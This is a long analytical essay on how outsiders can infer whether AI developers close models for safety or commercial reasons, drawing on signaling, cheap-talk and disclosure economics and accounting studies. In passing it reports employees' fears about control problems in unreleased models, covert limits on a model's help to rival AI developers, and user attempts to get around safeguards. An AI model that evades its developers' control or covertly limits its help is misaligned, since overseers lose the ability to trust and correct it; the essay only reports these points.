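# Inferring developers' motives for closing AI models from their behavior

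## Closing a model and the reasons a developer may have

Companies that build large AI models decide how much access to each one to give outsiders. Some publish the whole model for anyone to download. Others keep it on their own servers and sell access through a website or a programming interface, and some models are never offered to outsiders. Developers who hold a model back usually cite safety, saying that a freely available copy could help someone write malware or build a weapon. Critics usually reply that the developer is protecting its income. Outsiders can't observe a company's motives, so the dispute depends on what they can infer from its behavior.

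Developers mainly hold back a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the developer's permission, retrain it on new data and remove its safety training. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, that such a model need not be open source. Meta's Llama models, for example, come with a restrictive license and without their training code.

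### Degrees of closure

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) distinguishes six levels of openness, from fully closed through staged, hosted and programmatic access to downloadable and fully open. Bengio and colleagues give a similar scale with examples. Outsiders cannot use Google's Flamingo at all, and can use Midjourney's image model only through the company's own application. They can send requests to Claude 4 from their own software, and can download DeepSeek's R1 and run it themselves.

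Developers can restrict different things separately, which a single scale from open to closed hides. A developer can withhold a model's weights and still sell access to anyone who pays. Limiting access to chosen partners, as Anthropic did at first with its Mythos model in 2026, is much stricter, because ordinary customers get nothing. A developer can also give the weights away while keeping its training data, computing power and methods secret. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 companies out of 100 on what they disclose, and the Chinese open-weight developers DeepSeek and Alibaba got 32 and 26, well below the mean of 41. That mean was 17 points lower than a year earlier, though several of the criteria had also become harder.

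Some developers have switched between open and closed releases. OpenAI published the weights of GPT-1 in 2018. It withheld GPT-2 the next year, citing spam and offensive output, and released it nine months later. From GPT-3 on, it withheld both weights and training procedures, as *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) recounts, and much of the industry did the same. In 2025 OpenAI published weights again, for its gpt-oss models. Meta went from the open-weight Llama to the closed Muse Spark. According to *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, by the analyst firm RedMonk, 51% of the 96 models the firm tracks are open in some fashion, but the best-performing American ones are all closed.

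### Candidate reasons

The main safety reason for withholding weights is that a release cannot be undone. Hosting sites can delete a dangerous model, but Bengio and colleagues note that determined users will already have copies, and the developer cannot force a repair on any of them. In March 2023, the weights of an early Llama model leaked beyond the applicants Meta had approved. Meta fought the spread of the copies, then published the weights of Llama 2 in July. A developer that keeps the weights can enforce its rules, watch for abuse and cut users off. The researcher Toby Shevlane named this arrangement structured access, and *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) discusses it alongside other release schemes. The strength of this reason depends on the marginal risk, meaning the risk a release adds to what existing models and tools already allow. Withholding the weights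 prevents little harm if a comparable model is already free to download.

A developer may also fear speeding up its rivals. In the system card (the technical document published with a model) for Fable 5, the public version of Mythos, Anthropic wrote that it worried about "accelerating other AI developers" who might lack adequate safeguards. Ben Thompson, who writes on the business of technology, quotes the card in Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*. Because of this worry, Anthropic built in hidden limits on the model's help with developing frontier language models, which by its own estimate affected about 0.03% of traffic. It later replaced them with an open hand-off to an older model. The developers Anthropic considers reckless are also its competitors, so slowing them serves both safety and its commercial interests, which makes the two motives very hard to tell apart.

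The revenue motive is supported by unusually concrete evidence. Zhang Yaqi's *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%* reports a study by the research institute Epoch AI of the Chinese developer Zhipu, which opened the weights of GLM-5.3-Flash on August 26, 2026. Zhipu was selling the model on OpenRouter, a marketplace where customers choose among companies that host the same model. Within a day it had 12 competitors, and by September 15 it had 26, eight of them cheaper. In 20 days, Zhipu's share of the model's traffic on OpenRouter fell from 88% to 22% and its daily volume fell by 70%, although total use of the model grew by 17%. OpenRouter customers can switch hosts easily, so the figures probably overstate what a developer with long corporate contracts would lose. They still help explain why, as RedMonk quotes him, Matt Garman, the head of Amazon's cloud business, told analysts, "If I spent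 billions to build it, I wouldn't give it away."

Not every company's interest runs that way. NVIDIA sells more chips when people run open models, and IBM sells consulting around its own.

A developer may also close a model for fear of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. RedMonk attributes some of the growing American reluctance to release weights to this fear, though it calls the accusations against Chinese companies unsubstantiated. But a rival can distill from any model that answers its questions, even if the weights are closed. Withholding weights limits the rival to a service where the developer can set terms and look for suspicious traffic. Only restricting access shuts the rival out, so fear of distillation explains a partners-only release better than it explains an ordinary paid product.

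Similarly, a shortage of computing capacity is a plausible reason to limit customers but a poor reason to withhold weights, because publishing them lets other companies pay to run the model. When Anthropic limited access to Mythos, skeptics wondered whether it lacked the capacity to meet demand, according to Lee's *Anthropic's Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI* (2026); Anthropic said the restriction was purely about safety. Fortune's *Has the AI race shifted* (2026) attributes Chinese firms' turn to open weights to a shortage of chips, which led them to let overseas cloud providers run much of the computation.

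Legal liability bears most directly on secrecy about training. All three editions of Stanford CRFM's Foundation Model Transparency Index found that companies disclose little about the copyright status, licensing and personal information in their data, and a company that itemizes its sources makes it easier for others to sue over them. A developer might also fear lawsuits over harm done with a model it gave away. That fear is about money, but it grows with the danger of the model, so it doesn't fit neatly into either the commercial or the safety category.

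Sometimes a developer closes a model because of a government order rather than by choice. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, and Anthropic responded by disabling both models for every customer. It disputed the grounds for the order, arguing that other public models could find the same minor vulnerabilities. It would be a mistake to count that closure as evidence of Anthropic's caution or greed.

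Finally, a developer may close a model to protect or improve its own reputation. It may fear headlines about what the model wrote, which was part of OpenAI's stated worry over GPT-2. It may also gain from announcing that the model is too dangerous to sell, since this advertises how capable the model is. Thompson has some sympathy with the cynics who see Anthropic's warnings as marketing.

### What makes a reason the motive

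A developer can have a reason to close a model without acting on it. The useful test is counterfactual, so a reason was a motive if the developer would have decided differently without it, with everything else unchanged. Which reason the developer mentioned most or felt most strongly about does not matter under this definition.

A developer's reasons for closing a model have to outweigh the benefits of opening it, such as wider adoption and free improvements from outside researchers. In the four cases below, suppose these benefits are worth 10 to the developer in some common unit, and that it closes the model whenever its safety concern and its commercial gain from closure add up to more than 10.

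| Case | Safety concern | Commercial gain | If the safety concern vanished | If the commercial gain vanished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety alone suffices | 12 | 3 | Opens | Stays closed |
| Commerce alone suffices | 3 | 12 | Stays closed | Opens |
| Either suffices | 12 | 12 | Stays closed | Stays closed |
| Both are needed | 7 | 7 | Opens | Opens |

Real motives do not come in common units and may not simply add, but the arithmetic illustrates a point that arguments about AI companies tend to miss. When money and safety are each sufficient reason to close a model, the decision is overdetermined, and applying the counterfactual test to one reason at a time will not reveal a motive. The critic is right that the company would have closed the model for money alone, and the company is right that it would have done so for safety alone. But each side usually wants to make the stronger claim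 that the developer would have opened the model without the reason that side cites, and that claim is false. When both reasons are needed, each side can truthfully say that its reason was decisive.

Alibaba and Zhipu seem to have closed models for commercial reasons alone, at least for a time. In 2026, Chi-gyu Hwang reported in the Korean outlet DigitalToday, citing the South China Morning Post, that both were keeping their latest models closed to make money from cloud access. Zhipu later opened GLM-5.3-Flash and then lost traffic, which suggests that even a strong revenue motive does not always prevail. Clear cases of closing a model for safety alone are harder to find. GPT-2 may be one, since OpenAI eventually published the weights, but its motive for doing so is also unclear. Its worry may have faded, or it may have given in to criticism.

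The discussion so far treats each company as having a single view, but people within a company can disagree. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources to describe the arguments inside the two developers. Some people there think the control problems with unreleased models are fixable, others would keep the most powerful models for internal use, and others want training to stop. Researchers told Mills they feared that executives would choose profit over safety. An Anthropic spokesperson responded that the company may hold back "even when it costs us", and added that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

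On a committee deciding whether to close a model, the head of security might vote to close it because of cyberattacks and the head of sales because of margins. Each has a single, clear motive, but either vote may have been enough to close the model, or both may have been needed, depending on how the committee decides. An honest interview with either person would not settle which. Asking about the company's motive therefore means asking about its procedure, specifically which consideration, if it had dropped out of the discussion, would have led these people under these rules to a different result.

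### Why closing a flagship proves so little

Thompson argues that developers lose billions building models that rivals then distill and undercut, so they need direct relationships with users, data from real use, and a way to keep competitors behind. Anthropic's safety policies keep supplying these things. For instance, the company began retaining customers' data for 30 days to catch attempts to get around its safeguards. It said it would not train on the data, but this is the kind of data a developer needs to improve its models. Thompson calls it "the most beautiful coincidence in the world" that every such policy is also good for business.

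He thinks Anthropic "really believes" that it alone takes the danger of superintelligence seriously, and he does not conclude that it is lying. In his view, this belief unites the company, whereas OpenAI spent years fighting internally over whether it was a research lab or a consumer business. He compares Anthropic to Apple, which presents self-serving decisions as good for users and is often right.

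The essay overstates how closely Anthropic's policies match its business interests. Thompson himself mentions the company's dispute with the Department of War, in which it held out for tighter controls on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and it is hard to see that as good for business. He also allows that the data policy might lose it customers. But his point about sincerity still holds. Critics who show that a policy is profitable have not shown that the people who made it are insincere, and defenders who show that those people are sincere have not shown what the company would have done without the profit.

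The likelihood ratio measures how much an observation should change an outsider's view of which of two explanations is true. It is the probability of the observation if one explanation is true, divided by its probability if the other is. Multiplying the outsider's prior odds by this ratio gives the updated odds. A developer worried about misuse would very probably close its flagship, meaning its most capable model, and so would a developer worried about revenue. If the probability is 0.9 in both cases, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. The 0.9 is only illustrative, but both probabilities must be high, given that the best American models are all closed.

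Closing a model is evidence that the developer had some strong reason to do so. If a developer with such a reason would close its flagship 90% of the time, and one without would close it only 20% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 4.5 in favor of a strong reason.

An observation is stronger evidence of motive when it is more likely under one explanation than the other. Suppose a developer turns down a large contract because it would have to loosen access to its model, and this has probability 0.6 if safety alone explains the closure and 0.2 if commerce alone does. The ratio is 3, so someone who began at even odds should now think safety three times as likely as commerce, and a skeptic who began at 4 to 1 against safety should move to 4 to 3 against. Ratios from further observations multiply in the same way, provided the observations are independent. Two interviews with the same executive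 in the same week are closer to one observation than to two.

Even then, it is hard to rule out that the developer had ample safety reasons and ample commercial ones. Such a developer might also refuse the contract, perhaps with probability 0.5, so the refusal favors safety alone over both motives by a likelihood ratio of only 1.2. Proof that a company cares about harm therefore does little to show that money played no part in the closure. Showing that requires evidence of what closing the model was worth to the company and whether it would have opened the model if closing it had been worth nothing.

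## What economic theory and company reports show about signals and silence

Economists have long studied people and companies that know something about themselves and gain if others believe a flattering version of it. Outsiders can see only what these people and companies do, announce and leave out. The basic models of such actions, announcements and omissions date from 1973 to 1985 and concern job applicants, salesmen and share prices. Accounting researchers later tested some of the models on company reports. Companies, much like AI developers, have several competing motives for withholding information.

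### Delay as a costly signal

A costly signal is an act that an insincere sender would find too expensive to imitate. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) worked out when such an act can exist. In his example, some job applicants will produce 1 unit of value and others 2. An employer cannot tell them apart before hiring but can see how much education each has. Education does not affect output in this model, but each unit costs the weaker applicants 1, in money and effort, and the stronger ones half as much.

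Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* units of education and 1 to everyone else. If y* is more than 1, the weaker applicants won't get the education, because it would cost them more than the raise. If y* is less than 2, the stronger applicants still will. When y* is between 1 and 2, the rule therefore sorts applicants perfectly, and the employer's experience with the people it hires confirms the rule. This works only because education costs less for applicants who have the trait the employer wants. If it cost everyone the same, everyone would respond the same way and the employer would learn nothing.

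An AI developer can send the same kind of signal by holding back a finished model for T months and saying it needs the time to make the model safe. Suppose the delay costs it a profit of p each month. A sincere developer, meaning one that counts harm to outsiders as its own loss, values the harm avoided at s a month, while an insincere one values it at zero. Each gains B if outsiders come to believe it is careful, perhaps because customers trust it more or regulators treat it more leniently.

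The insincere developer would pay pT for something worth B, so it won't imitate the delay if T is more than B/p. The sincere developer pays only (p − s)T, so it will accept the delay if T is less than B/(p − s). The delay therefore separates the two when

B/p < T < B/(p − s).

Spence's general condition has the same form, but with the two groups' costs per unit of education replacing p and p − s, and a raise of 1 replacing B. If p is $50 million a month, s is $30 million a month and B is $120 million, T must be between 2.4 and 6 months.

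| Length of delay | Cost to the insincere developer | Cost to the sincere developer | Who delays to gain 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 100 | 40 | Both |
| 4 months | 200 | 80 | Only the sincere one |
| 7 months | 350 | 140 | Neither |

Even a developer that doesn't care would be willing to delay for two months to look as if it did. But seven months is longer than even a developer that does care would wait, so outsiders who required it would wrongly conclude that no developer cares.

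The result depends heavily on p. If the developer is short of computing capacity, it could not have served many customers anyway, so p might fall to 10. The four-month delay then costs the insincere developer 40 for a gain of 120, so it imitates, and the delay is weak evidence of sincerity. Only a delay of more than 12 months would deter it. The sincere developer now avoids more harm each month (30) than it loses in profit (10), so it would delay even if nobody were watching. Skeptics raised this possibility about Mythos when they asked whether Anthropic had the capacity to serve it.

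Outsiders rarely know p, but they can account for their uncertainty about it. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 30% chance that capacity was short. A sincere developer would delay for four months in either case, while an insincere one would do so only if capacity was short, so with probability 0.3. The likelihood ratio is 1/0.3, or about 3.3 in favor of sincerity. If the chance of a shortage is 60%, the ratio falls to 1.7. Evidence about data center capacity can therefore matter more to the dispute than anything the developer says about the delay.

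B, the value of being thought careful, is just as hard to observe. If B is 240 instead of 120, perhaps because a government is about to choose a supplier, the insincere developer will accept the 200 cost of a four-month delay, and the delay no longer distinguishes it from a sincere one. Publicity has a similar effect. If holding the model back brings attention worth 25 a month, the insincere developer's net cost falls to 25 a month, and a four-month delay costs it only 100, less than a B of 120.

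Spence also showed that applicants may all get an education even when employers can't learn anything about ability from it, because employers would take its absence as proof of weakness. The same could happen with AI developers. Suppose that half of them are sincere, and that the press treats any company that skips a staged rollout as reckless and all others as average. Being treated as average is then worth half of B, or 60, which is more than the 50 that a one-month staged rollout costs an insincere developer. Every developer would therefore stage its releases, and nobody could tell from the practice which ones were sincere.

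If outsiders instead give no credit for any delay, B is zero and the insincere developer has no reason to delay unless delay costs it nothing. Only developers for which the harm avoided exceeds the lost profit still hold models back. A cynical public would therefore see fewer delays, but each would be better evidence of the developer's motives, provided that capacity was not short and the delay brought no useful publicity.

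Spence also points out that a signal needs enough gradations. If applicants can get only 1 or 3 units of education, stronger applicants can't stand out, because 1 unit is too easy to imitate and the raise isn't worth the burden of 3. Publishing weights also offers few gradations. A sincere developer may find that every act available to it is either too easy to convince anyone or too burdensome to take, so the lack of a convincing signal is weak evidence of insincerity.

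Employers eventually find out how productive their hires are, and in Spence's equilibrium their beliefs match what they find. But nobody finds out for certain why a developer delayed a model, so a belief such as "companies that wait four months are sincere" could be wrong for years and go uncorrected.

Spence restricted his model to people who enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honest signaling. AI developers release models repeatedly. A developer caught faking a signal loses credibility for its later releases, but one that is not caught can benefit from a single expensive delay across many releases, which makes B larger than it looks from one release.

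Even a delay that distinguishes the two developers shows only that s is substantial. The developer may still have had enough commercial reason to close the model.

### When cheap talk informs

A developer's explanation of its own decision is usually cheap talk, meaning that making the statement carries no direct penalty, whether it is true or false. Listeners shouldn't necessarily ignore it, though. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) analyzed a sender who knows a fact and reports on it to a receiver, whose action then affects them both. In equilibrium, the sender effectively divides the possible facts into ranges and reveals only which range contains the truth.

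A numerical example shows why the sender reports in bands. Suppose that a model's danger is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, that only the developer knows it, and that a regulator wants the level of restrictions to equal the danger. The developer wants restrictions 10 points higher, perhaps because strict rules burden smaller rivals more. Each side's loss is proportional to the square of the gap between the restrictions it wants and those the regulator sets. The developer cannot credibly report an exact number. If the regulator took such reports at face value, a developer with a danger of 50 would report 60, and the regulator would soon learn to discount the reports.

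The developer can still report danger honestly if it uses only two words. Suppose it says "low" for a danger below 30 and "high" for anything above. The regulator sets restrictions at the middle of the band, 15 for "low" and 65 for "high". A developer at exactly 30 would like restrictions of 40, which is 25 away from both, so it doesn't care which word it uses. Below 30 it prefers the response to "low", and above 30 it prefers the response to "high", so it has no reason to lie even though lying carries no penalty.

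How much the developer's words convey depends on how far apart the two sides' preferences are. With a gap of 2 points instead of 10, up to five bands are possible. With a gap of 25 or more, only one band remains, and the developer's words convey nothing. In general, Crawford and Sobel show that the receiver does better as the two sides' preferences become more similar, if both settle on the most informative pattern. A less informative pattern is always possible too, because a receiver who ignores everything gives the sender no reason to say anything meaningful. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrected errors in the original proof that the banded equilibria exist and confirmed the theorem.

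The result applies unevenly to what AI developers say. When a developer warns a software company about a flaw that its model found, both want the flaw fixed, so the company has good reason to believe the warning. When a developer tells a regulator how dangerous its model is, their interests overlap only in part, so the regulator should expect, at best, a true but imprecise account. When a developer says that it closed a model for safety, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, because sincere and insincere companies both want the public to believe this and would both say it.

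Another difficulty is that the receiver in Crawford and Sobel's model knows how far apart the two sides' preferences are, while outsiders in the dispute over closed models are trying to find that out. They cannot use a developer's warnings to settle its motive when they need a view of the motive to decide how much to trust the warnings. A statement is more credible when only one type of speaker would want to make it. A company that admits to closing a model for revenue gives up the credit that comes with the safety explanation, so listeners can usually believe the admission.

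### Why silence should count against a company

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most of the theory of direct communication into cheap talk models and models of verifiable disclosure, in which the speaker can keep quiet but cannot lie. When listeners can check what a company says, the theory implies that they should draw harsh conclusions from its silence.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explains the argument with boxes of apples. A box can hold up to 100, and the seller knows how many are in it. The seller may leave the box unlabeled or understate the number, but may not overstate it. A seller with 100 apples would label the box, since buyers would pay more. Buyers therefore know that an unlabeled box holds at most 99, which gives a seller with 99 a reason to label as well. The same reasoning applies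 to a seller with 98, then 97, and so on. A rational buyer concludes that an unlabeled box is empty, and that a box labeled "at least six" holds exactly six. Economists call this unraveling.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who can withhold data about a product but cannot misreport it. The buyer adopts what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism" and assumes the worst that is consistent with the report, so the salesman's best response is to disclose everything. The buyer can make this assumption without thinking the salesman dishonest, because a salesman with better news would have mentioned it.

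Critics of closed models often rely on an informal version of this argument. Suppose a developer says it withheld a model's weights because tests showed the model would help people make biological weapons, but doesn't publish the results. Strong results would support its explanation. By Grossman's reasoning, a developer with very strong results would publish them, then one with fairly strong results would too, and so on, until outsiders could conclude that the silent developer had found almost nothing.

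The argument works only if outsiders can check what the developer discloses. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which anyone can measure, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor, which is too vague to test. "Too dangerous to release" resembles the doctor's claim. A score on a named test is more like the diamond's weight, but only if someone outside the company can rerun the test. Closure makes that harder because outsiders have no copy of the model. They can still test a model that the developer sells, although the version on sale may have safeguards that the tested version lacked. If the developer gives access only to chosen partners, everyone else depends on those partners to report what they find.

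The buyer must also know that the seller is holding something back. Milgrom states that his main result assumes an extreme form of verification, in which the buyer can check even a statement like "I have reported everything I know." He also studied a buyer who can take in only some of the data. If the seller has ten observations and the buyer can absorb three, the seller reports the best three, and the buyer assumes that the other seven are no better than the worst of those. Readers of a long system card are in a similar position and should assume that the developer featured the tests that best support its case.

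When no one can verify a product's quality, Grossman proposes that the seller offer a warranty on something the buyer can observe. A buyer may be unable to judge how well a car is built but can see whether it breaks down, so a seller who offers less than a full warranty against breakdowns reveals a poor product. No one can verify a developer's motive either, but the developer could promise to publish the weights after an event that outsiders can see, such as someone else releasing a comparable model for free. By then most of the marginal risk has gone, so a developer that closed its model only for safety would lose little by keeping the promise, while one protecting its revenue could lose a lot.

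Refusing to make such a promise would be only modest evidence against the safety explanation. A careful developer might doubt that anyone can define "comparable" in advance, or worry that two freely available models would do more harm than one.

### When silence means less

In practice companies do not disclose everything, and theorists have offered two main reasons why silence may be innocent. The first is the cost of disclosure. Robert Verrecchia's *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) adds a proprietary cost, the loss a company suffers when disclosure helps its competitors. Suppose a company's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, only its managers know it, and revealing it costs 10. Companies worth more than 20 disclose, and the rest stay silent. Investors price the silent ones at their average value of 10. A company worth exactly 20 ends up with 10 either way, because revealing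 its value would cost it 10.

Silence is still bad news in this case, but only moderately so. If the cost rises to 25, companies worth up to 50 stay silent. At a cost of 50, nobody discloses and silence carries no information. As *Discretionary Disclosure* (Richarson, 2001) summarizes Verrecchia's work, the threshold for disclosure rises with the cost and falls as the information becomes more precise, because withholding precise information hurts a company more. This implies that outsiders should be more suspicious of a developer that withholds a clean numerical result than of one that withholds its testers' mixed impressions.

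The other reason is that the company may have nothing to disclose. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, defines information as proprietary if revealing it could change the company's future earnings, before senior managers' pay is deducted. He asks why managers also withhold information that is not proprietary, such as earnings forecasts, which affect the share price but not the earnings. One reason he gives is that investors are unsure whether the managers have any information, so they can't tell a company withholding bad news from one with no news.

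Suppose, on the same scale of 0 to 100, that there is an even chance that managers know their company's value, and that companies whose managers don't know it are worth 50 on average. Investors then value every silent company at about 41, not far below average, and informed companies worth less than that stay silent. If the chance that managers know rises to 90%, the valuation of silent companies falls to about 24. It approaches zero as the chance approaches 100%, which is Grossman's result.

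Outsiders can often estimate this chance for an AI developer. A small company that has never mentioned testing its models for weapons-related knowledge may not have done it. A company with a large safety team and a published policy of testing every flagship model almost certainly has results, so its silence about them should lower an outsider's opinion much more. Promising to test therefore exposes a company to more suspicion, which is a little unfair, but the company can avoid this by publishing its results.

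The excuse of costly disclosure is harder for outsiders to assess, because the cost may come from either commercial or safety concerns. Competitors might learn from a detailed test report how the developer trained its model, and attackers might learn which questions to ask. The risk from attackers isn't a proprietary cost in the accounting sense, but it raises the threshold for disclosure in the same way. To tell the two motives apart, outsiders have to look at what the company withholds. Recipes for a pathogen are dangerous to publish, while the total computing power used in training is much less dangerous and quite useful to a rival.

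AI developers' low scores on Stanford CRFM's transparency index show that they are far from full disclosure. At least one of Grossman's assumptions must therefore fail in AI, and probably several do. The theory cannot identify which, but the accounting studies can help.

### How accounting researchers separated motives

American rules require large companies to report results for their main lines of business, but managers have some freedom to merge one line into another, which hides its profits. One possible motive is proprietary costs, since a very profitable line would attract competitors. Another is agency costs, which arise when managers' interests differ from shareholders'. For example, a manager who uses money from strong divisions to prop up weak ones would want to hide the weak ones from shareholders.

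Proprietary costs give managers a reason to hide their most profitable segments, and agency costs give them a reason to hide their least profitable ones. A hidden segment alone is consistent with either motive, just as a closed flagship model is consistent with both the safety and the commercial explanation. Researchers therefore needed to see what companies had hidden to tell the motives apart.

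*Segment Profitability and the Proprietary and Agency Costs of Disclosure* (2007), by Philip Berger and Rebecca Hann, uses a change in reporting rules to identify what companies had concealed about their business segments. In the late 1990s, American regulators replaced a rule that left managers a lot of discretion with one that required them to report segments as they organized the business internally. Companies adopting the new rule also had to restate earlier results. Berger and Hann collected the restated segments by hand and compared them with the segments that the same companies had originally reported.

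The results fit the agency explanation. Managers had tended to hide segments whose profits were low compared with an industry benchmark, especially in companies where agency problems looked severe. The evidence on proprietary costs was mixed. The study covers only what the new rule forced companies to disclose, and companies could still merge some business lines afterwards. Segment profits also depend on how managers divide shared costs.

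An equivalent study of AI developers would need a law or court order requiring them to publish risk assessments they had completed for earlier models but withheld. Researchers could compare these assessments with what the developers said when they closed the models. Findings of serious danger would support the safety explanation, and findings of little danger would weaken it. A rule that covered only future models would be less useful, because developers would write the new assessments knowing that outsiders would read them.

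In *Discretionary Disclosure in Financial Reporting* (2011), Daniel Bens, Philip Berger and Steven Monahan used confidential US Census Bureau records on individual plants, so they did not need a rule change. They grouped each company's plants by detailed industry code and treated each group as a "pseudo-segment", a line of business the company might have reported. They then checked whether the company had reported it separately or included it in a larger segment.

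Companies were more likely to fold a pseudo-segment into another segment when the proprietary and agency costs of reporting it were higher, and when the rules gave them more room to do so. Both motives played a part among companies that reported several segments, but the researchers found no sign of the agency motive among companies that reported only one. This difference is a reason not to ask why "AI companies" in general close their models. The weakness of the design is that the researchers, not the managers, drew the boundaries of the pseudo-segments. They could therefore mistake a company that runs two industry codes as a single business for one that is concealing a segment. Other researchers need the Census Bureau's permission to check the work.

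For AI, the equivalent of the plant records would be a developer's internal test results and the notes of whoever decided on the release. Outsiders mostly lack these. When the developer sells access to the model, they can rebuild part of the record by running their own tests and comparing the results with the published system card. A large gap would show that the developer had described the model selectively, but outsiders could not be sure that its staff had seen the same results before deciding on the release.

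Robert Verrecchia and Joseph Weber's *Redacted Disclosure* (2006) uses publicly available contracts. Public companies in the United States must file their important contracts with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), but they may ask to black out parts whose publication would harm them competitively. Readers can detect this concealment because the redactions show that information is missing and roughly where.

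Verrecchia and Weber found that companies in more competitive industries redacted more, as the proprietary cost theory predicts, and that companies raising outside capital redacted less. Shares of companies that redacted also cost more to trade, a sign that investors worried about trading with someone better informed. Companies seem to have weighed competitive harm against the drawbacks of withholding information from investors.

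The findings are correlations across companies, and companies that redact may differ from others in ways the data do not capture. The SEC's rule also obscures motives, because a company that wants to hide an embarrassing contract has to claim competitive harm. Competition is also hard to measure, and Dedman and Lennox reported in 2009 that the usual industry measures were at best weakly related to how much competition managers said they faced.

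This design carries over to AI fairly well. Developers sometimes publish safety reports with passages removed, and they leave whole topics out of their system cards. Researchers can sort these gaps by subject and ask whether an attacker or a competitor would gain more from each piece of missing information. For example, a developer that withheld information only for safety would be open about the licensing of its training data, since that helps no one build a weapon. Most developers are not open about it, and fear of misuse can hardly explain why.

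Comparing companies works less well because there are so few of them. With only the 13 in the Stanford index, researchers couldn't separate the effect of closer rivals on how much a developer withholds from the effects of size, country and business model. They would do better to compare decisions by the same developer, such as the models it opened and the ones it closed in the same year.

In *Voluntary Disclosure and Equity Offerings* (2000), Mark Lang and Russell Lundholm compared the number of disclosures a small group of companies made before selling new shares with the number made by similar companies that were not selling. Starting about six months before the offering, the sellers made many more disclosures, particularly in the categories where managers had the most discretion. The increase remained after Lang and Lundholm controlled for current and future earnings, and it tended to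 be largest where existing shareholders were also selling.

Companies may disclose more before a share offering to give investors the facts they need, or managers may be trying to push up the price. Lang and Lundholm used later share prices to distinguish between these motives. Companies that had kept a steady level of disclosure saw their shares rise before the offering and fall only slightly when they announced it. Companies that had sharply increased their disclosure also saw their shares rise beforehand, but the shares fell much further at the announcement and continued to do badly afterwards. This pattern fits hype better than an effort to inform investors, although the sample is small and the managers' intentions are inferred from prices.

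Outsiders can repeat the counting part of this study with public material. They can record how often a developer warns about the dangers of its models, compare the months before a funding round with other months, and do the same for developers that were not raising money. They would need to allow for new models, as Lang and Lundholm allowed for earnings, because a developer may raise money soon after building a model that worries its staff. The price test is harder to repeat because a developer whose shares do not trade has no daily price that could rise on its warnings and fall back later, and funding rounds set valuations too rarely to show that pattern.

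## Where safety and commercial explanations predict different behavior

Knowing what a developer with no safety concern would do helps identify behavior that would reveal a developer's motive. In economic models, such a developer does not always keep everything closed, so openness does not necessarily count in a developer's favor.

### A developer with no safety concern

In *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) study a developer that sets a price and a degree of openness now and will face a rival later. In the current version, from November 2026, the developer has one customer, a company that must spend money adapting the model to its application. Openness, η, covers everything that makes this adaptation cheaper, including downloadable weights, documentation, tools and permissive license terms. A developer can therefore become less open by this definition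 without restricting access to the weights.

In the first period the customer decides how good to make its application, and the quality Q₁ also determines how much people use it. The customer earns θ per unit of use, pays the developer a fee of w₁ per unit, and spends cQ₁²/(1 + η₁) on adaptation, where c sets how expensive adaptation is. Its profit is highest at

Q₁ = (1 + η₁)(θ − w₁) / 2c,

so a lower fee and greater openness both lead to more use.

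In the second period a rival offers an equally capable model at a low fee, and the customer compares what each model would cost to adapt. Whatever the developer published earlier also helps with the rival's model, for instance because the same tools work on both. This divides the cost of adapting the rival's model by 1 + η₁. But the customer has also learned the quirks of the developer's own model, which divides the cost of adapting that one by 1 + kQ₁. The number k measures how much each unit of use teaches the customer about that model and no other. If both developers charge the low fee, the customer stays when

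kQ₁ ≥ η₁,

meaning that its private experience is worth at least as much as the public help it could take to the rival.

The developer can charge a high or a low fee in the first period, and only three strategies are worth considering. Under Harvest, it charges the high fee, opens fully and lets the customer leave. Under Defend, it charges the high fee but opens only as far as it can without losing the customer. Under Dominate, it charges the low fee, which increases use and learning enough that it can be fairly open and still keep the customer. The table uses the paper's formulas and illustrative values (θ = 5, c = 1, fees of 2.5 and 0.5, and a maximum openness of 1.5).

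| Strength of learning, k | Profit from Harvest | Profit from Defend | Profit from Dominate | Openness under the best strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 7.81 | 6.79 | 5.08 | 1.50 |
| 0.20 | 7.81 | 7.92 | 7.16 | 0.33 |
| 0.25 | 7.81 | 8.64 | 9.00 | 1.29 |

The developer's optimal openness drops from 1.5 to about 0.32 when k passes 0.19, rises gradually to 0.42, and jumps to 1.14 when k passes 0.24. Harvest earns the same at every k, all of it in the first period. It is the best strategy when k is 0.10, because the developer could keep the customer at the high fee only by cutting openness to 0.14, and it would lose more from reduced use now than it would gain from keeping the business later. When k is 0.20, an openness of 0.33 is low enough to keep the customer at the high fee, so Defend is best, earning 4.17 now and 3.75 later. When k is 0.25, Dominate is best because it earns 6.43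 later, although it earns only 2.57 now.

This economic model includes no danger from AI, yet the developer opens, closes and partly reopens its AI model as its customer becomes harder to lose. Other commercial changes also affect openness. If the rival has to pay to enter the market, the developer may limit openness to keep it out, but it opens fully when entry is too expensive for any rival. Even a small government subsidy for using the AI model can lead the developer to raise its fee and reduce openness. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) likewise treats openness as something a developer adjusts by degrees in response to competition. So a change in openness policy is not by itself a sign that the developer's concern about harm has changed.

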